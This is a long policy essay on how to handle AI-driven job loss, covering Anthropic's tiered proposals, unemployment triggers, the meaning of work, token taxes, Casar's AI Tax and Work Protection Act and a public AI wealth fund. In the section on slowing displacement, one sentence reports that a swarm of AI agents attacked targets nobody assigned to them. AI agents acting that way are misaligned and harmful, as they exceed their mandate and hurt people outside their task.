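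Traditional government retraining courses have had mixed results, while shorter programs connected to particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly. The shorter programs work by placing people in jobs that are in high demand, which is harder if AI keeps changing which jobs those are. Anthropic also wants better systems for matching people with vacancies, although it describes their measured effects as modest. It wants easier entry to licensed occupations as well. About 24% of American workers hold a license or certificate, and a state may not recognize one issued elsewhere.

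Wage insurance and retention credits protect people who already have jobs. So far, the clearest sign of harm is that employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. A graduate who has never worked has no previous salary to insure and no job for a company to preserve. Training and capital accounts could help such graduates, but Anthropic does not propose regular payments for them until Tier 2.

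If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic's proposal would rely mainly on unemployment insurance. Since 1970 a federal program has extended benefits in states with high unemployment. But its triggers can act late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. It cites research showing that longer benefits in the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending.

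Monthly relief payments would support people who had exhausted their benefits and new entrants who had searched for some time without finding a job. Those willing to work in understaffed fields, such as child care or infrastructure, would receive more. This addresses part of the objection in Monroe (2026), *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, that sweeping displacement would require responses beyond unemployment insurance.

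All this depends on state computer systems, many of which were overwhelmed by claims during the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency benefit extensions. Anthropic wants states to modernize them in advance. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes putting labor unions in charge of jobless benefits and retraining. He argues that this would bring workers into contact with unions and help them organize. Amodei says people need agency as well as money, but his list of policies gives workers no comparable say in how employers use AI.

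### When help could do harm

Some of the early measures suit a temporary shock but could make a lasting one worse. Suppose a company has no work for 20 of its 100 staff. If demand will return in a year, a subsidy to keep them on preserves their skills and saves the cost of hiring again. If demand will not return, the government keeps paying for jobs that are no longer needed, and the 20 workers put off looking for other work.

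Anthropic worries more that such measures would "entrench" the link between income and employment. If most people eventually have to live on something other than wages, a system that pays them only while they hold a job will leave out those who need help most. Anthropic therefore expects to phase out some Tier 1 and Tier 2 measures as conditions approach Tier 3. Retention credits seem the clearest candidate for phasing out. Wage insurance also requires a job, yet Anthropic would make it larger and longer-lasting in Tier 3.

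A government would also struggle to know when to switch, because in its first year or two a lasting fall in demand for labor looks much like a recession. Companies and workers that depended on a subsidy would have an incentive to call the problem temporary. Expiry dates in the original law would help, because Congress would then have to justify renewing the subsidy.

### Problems with the unemployment trigger

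The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, as a share of those who are either working or looking. It can therefore stay low while jobs disappear. Imagine a labor force of 100, of whom 95 have jobs and 5 are unemployed, and suppose that 5 of the 95 lose their jobs:

| | Employed | Looking for work | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95 | 5 | 5.0% |
| All five look for new jobs | 90 | 10 | 10.0% |
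| All five stop looking | 90 | 5 | 5.3% |

The same number of job losses can move the country from Tier 1 to Tier 2 if displaced workers keep looking for work, but not if they stop, because the unemployment rate counts only people who are searching. Workers are more likely to stop under enduring displacement, when they believe there are no jobs to find. Those who accept much worse jobs don't raise the rate either.

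Anthropic chose unemployment as its main trigger because governments measure it regularly and people understand it. It also tells governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers). Participation would reveal the problem in the example, since it falls when people stop looking for work. But Anthropic sets no thresholds for these other signals and does not explain what should happen if they worsen while unemployment stays at 5%.

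A banking crisis could also set off the trigger by pushing unemployment to 10% without AI playing any part, and rules on AI-driven layoffs would do little about it. A national rate also hides differences between places and occupations, which is a serious drawback if the effects of AI are as uneven as Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) predicts. A simple trigger suits extended benefits, which are right whatever caused the unemployment, but rules on how companies use AI need evidence that AI is responsible.

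### Slowing displacement

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI companies have some influence over whether their customers cut jobs. A business that doubles the productivity of ten employees can produce the same amount with five people or twice as much with ten. He calls the first choice "cost savings" and the second "innovation". He thinks AI companies can steer some customers toward innovation, though they will have to serve both kinds of customer to stay competitive. Anthropic says it offers customers training alongside its products, and it advises them to decide in advance how they will use the time AI frees up.

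This can help only where customers want to buy the extra output. Anthropic's influence also appears limited so far, since most of the client companies it interviewed were hiring less because of AI.

Amodei also thinks companies owe something to their existing employees. In the short term, they can look for ways to reassign people. In the long term, he suggests, companies that AI has made very rich could keep paying employees long after they stop producing economic value. In January he said Anthropic was considering options for its own employees and would share them soon.

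Such payments would depend on where someone worked when AI took over their job. A long-serving employee of a rich technology company might receive a salary for life, while a contractor or a graduate got nothing. Competition would also make the payments hard to sustain, because a rival startup has no former workforce to support.

Anthropic prefers common rules to voluntary restraint for the same reason: a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others. At Tier 2 disruption, it would support regulations and incentives that manage the pace of displacement, provided they applied to every firm. It cites *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which argues that the fastest rollout might be best for all if a government could fully compensate everyone who lost out. Since compensation is imperfect, a slower rollout can leave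 people better off even though it delays some of the gains.

This is a notable position for a company that sells AI, but Anthropic does not say what the rules would require. They might limit layoffs, tax them or delay certain uses of AI. Waiting until Tier 2, when unemployment reaches 10%, would also lose much of the benefit, because slowing displacement helps most before workers lose their jobs, and millions would already have lost theirs.

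Amodei's recent essays on slowing AI development do not fill this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but he argues for slower progress mainly because AI is speeding up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody assigned to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes five principles for legislation, none of them about employment. Slower development might delay job losses, but displacement also depends on how quickly businesses deploy the models they already have. In December, Amodei raised the risk to jobs again and opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry, according to EconoTimes.

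### Work and meaning

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how people would find meaning if AI did everything, and how they would survive economically. He attributes the brevity of his answer to "a lack of clear answers". He suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be empty, and could not have imagined how a modern economy would feed everyone or what people would do in it.

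Amodei argues that a task does not become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to trouble them much. He enjoys video games, swimming and trying to bike up a mountain faster, none of which has economic value. He thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. People who want achievement could still spend years on a difficult project, much as they now do research, try to become actors or found companies.

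He finds the economic question harder. He expects the present economic system to stop making sense in the long run, and he guesses at what might replace it. A large universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, might be a small part of the answer. AI systems might run a capitalist economy and distribute some of its output to people based on what the systems judge worth rewarding, with those judgments ultimately derived from human values. The economy might run on "Whuffie points", a reputation currency from a Cory Doctorow novel. Or people might remain economically valuable in a way economists have not foreseen. He warns that all these ideas have many possible problems and that some outcomes could be exploitative.

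His view of meaning has changed little since. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said he was "optimistic about meaning" but worried about economics and the concentration of power. In January 2026 he called purpose "a matter of attitude" and wrote that people need to stop basing their self-worth on the economic value they produce, though society might handle the change badly. In June he pointed out that people still devote their lives to chess, Go and mountaineering, and are admired for it, even though machines can do all of these better.

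Research on unemployment supports part of this and challenges the rest. *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes an Austrian village where most families lost their work when a textile factory closed. The villagers had far more free time and still had their families and neighbors, yet they did less with their days. Library lending fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. Men stood in the street for hours and could hardly say how they had spent their time.

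The villagers were also very poor, so the Marienthal study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann came closer in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), which followed the same German men over several years. The men's satisfaction with life dropped sharply when they became unemployed, and lost income explained only a small part of the drop. This supports Amodei's claim that income alone is not enough. It also suggests that his emphasis on relationships is too simple, because these men had not lost their families. Work itself provides some relationships, along with a routine and a sense of being needed.

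Other German evidence is more favorable to Amodei. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied when they retired, even though their daily lives changed little. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one anymore. This suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet a social expectation, which a society can change. However, retired people can look back on earlier work, while a 22-year-old who never finds a job cannot.

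The philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), goes further than Amodei and welcomes the end of most paid work, which he thinks is bad for many workers. He worries more that if machines make the discoveries and solve the important problems, people will no longer achieve much that makes a difference to the world, and may become passive. One of his answers is a life built around games in a broad sense, in which people choose goals for the sake of pursuing them.

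Amodei's examples of chess and mountaineering fit that life well, but research and founding companies fit it less well because people usually do them for the result. A surgeon who is not the best in the world still saves patients, since the best surgeon cannot operate on everyone. Once AI can treat every patient, that surgeon is no longer needed, which is a different loss from being second best. Relationships give Amodei a stronger reply than games do. A child who wants a parent to watch a school play does not want a better-qualified spectator instead, so the parent's presence matters however capable machines become.

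## Taxing AI and sharing its wealth

Supporting people through years without work would cost far more than wage insurance or longer unemployment benefits, and Amodei has suggested since May 2025 that AI companies should help to pay. In his first and most specific proposal, 3% of what customers paid to use a model would go to the government to redistribute. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI*, he conceded that this was against his own economic interest but called it "a reasonable solution to the problem". The idea is usually called a token tax because AI companies mostly bill by the token, though a levy on revenue does not require counting tokens.

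### How the proposal changed

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, a list of ideas from outside economists and policy researchers, grouped by how much disruption AI might cause. The middle group, for a scenario in which large parts of the workforce lose jobs or pay, included taxes on tokens or computing power. Anthropic did not endorse any of the ideas, but it said these taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its own revenue and profit.

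Amodei made a broader argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, that progressive taxation is the natural response to an enormous economy with very unequal incomes. He said the tax could be general or could target AI companies, but he gave no rate. He also told billionaires that supporting a well-designed tax was in their interest, because otherwise they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

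In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains (profits from selling shares and other assets) could pay for a universal basic income. In its policy framework, Anthropic listed levies on AI use, capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes and taxes on the digital sector as possible sources of revenue. All of these belong to Tier 3, for which Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies.

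Anthropic therefore dropped the proposed tax rate and now suggests the tax for the most severe disruption instead of moderate disruption. The company can reasonably say that nobody knows which tax a transformed economy would need. But a new tax takes years to legislate and set up, and Anthropic itself argues for designing responses before a crisis.

### What 3% would raise

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (November 2026). A 3% tax on that revenue would have raised $510 million. The same tax would have raised $42 million a year earlier, when quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion.

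The table extends the calculation to the $3 trillion AI industry that Amodei imagines in his argument about concentrated wealth, and then to an extreme case in which AI does all the world's work at a fifth of what human workers cost. It assumes that the United States could tax all of this revenue, that customers would not buy less, and that 340 million residents would share the money equally.

| Yearly AI revenue | A 3% tax raises | Per US resident |
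|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (Anthropic at its third-quarter pace) | $2 billion | $6 |
| $3 trillion | $90 billion | $265 |
| $12 trillion | $360 billion | $1,060 |

A universal basic income of $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than the total revenue of the $3 trillion industry. A 3% tax on that industry would provide each person with $22 a month, and a 30% tax would provide about $220. The Decoder reports that Amodei thinks the tax could raise trillions if AI develops as he expects. To raise $1 trillion in one year at 3%, companies would need AI revenue of $33 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy.

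The tax looks more useful if the money goes to fewer people. Anthropic's October list includes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for a program to retrain and support workers displaced by automation, which would initially cost about $700 million a year. A 3% tax on Anthropic alone would cover that almost three times over. If 17 million people, about a tenth of the American workforce, shared the $90 billion, each would receive about $5,300 a year, which would be a useful supplement but not enough to live on.

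### Why job loss weakens the tax system

American governments tax labor more heavily than capital, so their revenue depends on how the country divides its income between workers and owners:

tax revenue ÷ national income = (tax rate on labor × labor share) + (tax rate on capital × capital share)

Suppose tax rates are 25% on labor and 15% on capital. If workers receive 60% of national income, the government collects 21% of that income. If their share falls to 40%, it collects 19%. The economy would have to grow by about 10.5% to restore the original revenue, while more people needed support.

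Amodei expects growth on that scale, and it could more than make up the difference, because a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be more money. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel describe budget projections by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner. In every scenario, AI leaves federal debt lower than it would otherwise be, by 39 to 49% of GDP after three decades. The largest reduction comes when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to those at the top. Even in the best case, debt would still rise from 101% of GDP today to about 126%. If the government taxed the new capital income at ordinary rates, debt would end up below today's level.

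Some economists doubt that the labor share will fall. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, notes that workers' share of net income has stayed around 70% since 1940, and calls it unrealistic to think AI will make human labor obsolete. His figures are a good reason not to assume that the fall has begun. They are weaker evidence against Amodei's scenario, because no technology since 1940 has been a general substitute for human labor. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that workers can gain even while capital's share rises. If the economy doubled and labor's share fell from 60% to 40%, total pay would still grow by a third, though a large group of people could have no pay.

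When AI replaces a worker, how much tax the government recovers depends on what it taxes. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and pays $12,500 in tax, until AI takes over the work for $10,000. A 3% token tax on that $10,000 raises $300. If the employer keeps the $40,000 it saves as profit, the 21% federal corporate tax raises $8,400. If competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices, only a tax on their spending would reach it. The AI company might also owe tax on its own profit, but a 3% token tax cannot replace the $12,500 the worker used to pay.

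### Tokens, computing power or consumption

In *Preserving Fiscal Stability in the Age of Transformative AI* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood tie the choice of tax to who is using the economy's resources. While people still account for most consumption, governments can tax it even if few people earn wages. As Anthropic summarizes their argument, a tax on tokens sold to end users, which is in effect a consumption tax on one product, may also make sense at this stage.

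Both taxes fail if AI systems use much of what the economy produces. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and people consume $80 of them. A 10% consumption tax raises $8. If AI-run businesses instead put $80 into more chips and datacenters, people consume only $20 and the tax raises $2. Korinek and Lockwood think governments might then have to tax computing power and other hardware directly. This would discourage investment, but it might be the only way left to collect some of the wealth that AI produces. Since people are still the main consumers, their reasoning offers little support for taxing computing power today.

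The United States is the only developed country without a value-added tax, the most common broad tax on consumption. Each business pays the tax on its sales and claims back the tax it paid on its purchases, so the cost falls on the final buyer. To claim this refund, a business needs an invoice from its supplier, which gives tax officials a record of the supplier's sale. This makes the tax hard to evade. But very rich people spend only a small part of their wealth, so the tax would do little to reduce the fortunes that worry Amodei.

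### Collecting a tax on tokens

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on AI use that the seller adds at the point of sale. At a 3% rate, a provider would add $30 to an architecture firm's $1,000 monthly AI bill and send the $30 to the government. Tax officials would deal with a limited number of AI companies rather than millions of users.

They would still have to check what those companies reported. An auditor could compare a provider's declared sales with its bank receipts and with the AI expenses its business customers deduct on their tax returns. To check token counts, the auditor could buy access under another name, submit texts of known length and check that the company's records match. A provider that reported far fewer tokens than its computers could produce would have to explain the difference.

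Providers already track tokens for billing. But *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) points out that each company defines its own tokens and can change the definition, so the same prompt can produce different counts in different models. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how anyone would identify a single token in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

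This is a serious problem for a fixed charge per token. Suppose one model uses 10,000 tokens to review a contract and another uses 50,000, and both providers charge ten cents. A fixed charge would tax the second review five times as heavily, while a percentage of the price would tax them equally. But a company can avoid some of a percentage tax by hiding the price of AI, either by bundling it with other software or by selling it cheaply to an affiliate.

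### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representative Greg Casar of Texas tried to close both loopholes in a bill he introduced on 6 August 2026 with two fellow Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. A large AI company would calculate its tax in two ways and pay the higher amount, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*:

tax = the larger of (2% × value of tokens) and (3% × revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates)

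Suppose a company earns $100 million by selling tokens that would normally cost $200 million. Its tax would be $3 million based on revenue or $4 million based on the tokens, and it would pay the higher amount. At these rates, the token calculation determines the tax only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that he included both measures so that companies could not escape the tax by redefining a token.

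The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise with unemployment above that. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, unemployment is measured by U-4, a broader official rate that also counts people who want work but have recently stopped looking because they believe there is none. That would partly correct the weakness in Anthropic's unemployment trigger, though U-4 leaves out people who have not looked for work in more than a year.

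The money would go into a trust fund for a new Labor Department agency, the Work Protection Administration, modeled on the public works agency of the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofits to hire people in areas such as child care, elder care and housing construction. Under PRIA, the jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. If each job cost $60,000 a year, $90 billion would pay for 1.5 million jobs, a little under 1% of the American workforce. Higher rates during a crisis would pay for more.

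Casar prefers jobs to cash because he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic" and thinks Americans want to contribute. Anthropic also suggests public investment in work with people and communities, but only in Tier 3, where it would add unemployment benefits that gradually become equal for everyone, since paying people according to their old salaries becomes harder to justify after several years. These equal payments could later become a basic income.

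Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so there may be no sale to tax. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a statement from Casar's office, a company running such a model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This could be hard to enforce. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that uses AI and hires fewer junior lawyers without laying anyone off. Most of AI's effects on employment so far have been of this kind.

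The House referred the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) to its committees on education and the workforce and on taxation, according to the official record (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar's office cites Amodei's unemployment forecast in support of the bill, and the bill's 3% rate on revenue matches the one Amodei suggested in 2025. Anthropic did not answer when Fortune asked whether it supported the proposed taxes.

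### Whether to tax AI or capital

Gordon and Patel object that a tax on AI cannot both slow its adoption and raise much money, because the more it reduces companies' use of AI, the less there is to tax. At 3%, the tax is much more likely to raise money than to slow adoption. An employer that can replace a $50,000 worker with $10,000 of AI will not be deterred by another $300. Casar's office says the tax would save jobs by offsetting a tax break for automation, but at the starting rates nearly all the benefit to workers would have to come from spending the revenue.

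A token tax also falls on useful work. A hospital pays it when it uses AI to read scans, and a software company that sells to the hospital pays it too, so the tax can build up along a chain of suppliers. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding what businesses pay on their purchases. Casar replies that AI sales would grow as unemployment grew, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. He has a point about timing, because companies can sell a lot of AI without making a profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter when its revenue reached $17 billion, so a tax on operating profit would have raised nothing from it that quarter.

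Other critics warn that taxes will drive AI abroad. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports this argument from the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute, but they were discussing datacenters, which companies can build in other countries. A tax at the point of sale can depend on the customer's location instead. An American firm would pay the same surcharge whether the computers were in Virginia or Norway, provided the government could make foreign sellers collect it. Businesses could still avoid the tax by running open-weight models themselves.

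For a program as large as basic income, taxing capital more broadly looks better than taxing AI alone, because much of the gain may go to companies that use AI rather than those that sell it. Muresianu would rely on consumption taxes and the existing corporate tax, while Gordon and Patel favor stronger taxes on capital income. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that when past economic transformations changed the tax system, they led to broader taxes. A low token tax could still pay for early help to displaced workers and give officials practice in collecting the tax.

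Amodei suggests raising the capital gains rate, but shareholders owe the tax only when they sell, and if they die without selling, their heirs never pay tax on the earlier gains. A founder whose shares rose by $1 trillion could owe nothing for decades, whatever the rate. Wamhoff and colleagues describe a bill by Senator Ron Wyden that would tax very rich people each year on the increase in their shares' value, so such a founder would owe tax much sooner.

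### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of AI companies. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in their own stock. The shares would go to a state-owned investment fund under an independent board. According to Thomson Reuters, the tax would apply to businesses with more than $200 million in receipts from AI activities, including datacenters and advanced robotics. The bill text from his office would also require some companies to separate their AI business from the rest before paying.

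Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value each year, or around $1,000 per American in the first year. This is almost four times what a 3% tax on $3 trillion of AI revenue would raise, and payments could begin before AI revenue reached that level. But the payments would fall if share prices fell, and investors might put less money into new AI companies if they feared the one-time tax would be repeated.

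The fund might also struggle to both pay people and keep its influence. Many young technology companies pay no dividends, so it might have to sell shares to pay people. If it started with half of each company and sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would own about 30% after ten years.

Anthropic lists sovereign wealth funds and worker ownership of AI companies among its Tier 3 candidates. It did not tell Fortune whether it supported public ownership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies.

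### Giving the money away

Amodei also believes that rich people have a duty to give. In January 2026 he wrote that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and he criticized wealthy people in the technology industry who had come to see philanthropy as useless or fraudulent. If the founder in his example, with $1.5 trillion, made the same pledge, that founder would give $1.2 trillion to charity and keep $300 billion, still half of what Rockefeller's share of the economy would be worth today.

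Donors can act before Congress does, and they can help people in other countries, whom an American basic income would leave out. But the pledge binds only those who make it, and the donors decide who benefits. A founder who puts shares into a foundation and chooses its board can no longer spend the money personally but keeps much of the influence that comes with it.

### Who would have the power

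Most of these proposals would do little to reduce the political influence of the very rich. A token tax or a consumption tax would leave founders with the same shares and votes. A basic income would protect people from poverty, but it would not restore their political leverage, because a government could cut the payments. People would have somewhat more leverage if they owned shares in their own names, as in Anthropic's capital accounts, because taking property is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

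An annual tax on rising share values would change ownership more if founders had to sell shares to pay it. Sanders's fund would change ownership fastest. If the fund ended up with half of a company, a founder's 5% stake would shrink to 2.5%, and the fund's board could outvote any other single shareholder if the fund's shares carried full voting rights.

However, that board would be a new center of power. Paying every citizen from AI profits would give a government that already relied on AI for growth another reason to protect the industry, and voters might resist safety rules that reduced their payments. Relying heavily on a token tax would create a similar incentive. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would depend less on AI companies but would also have less influence over them.
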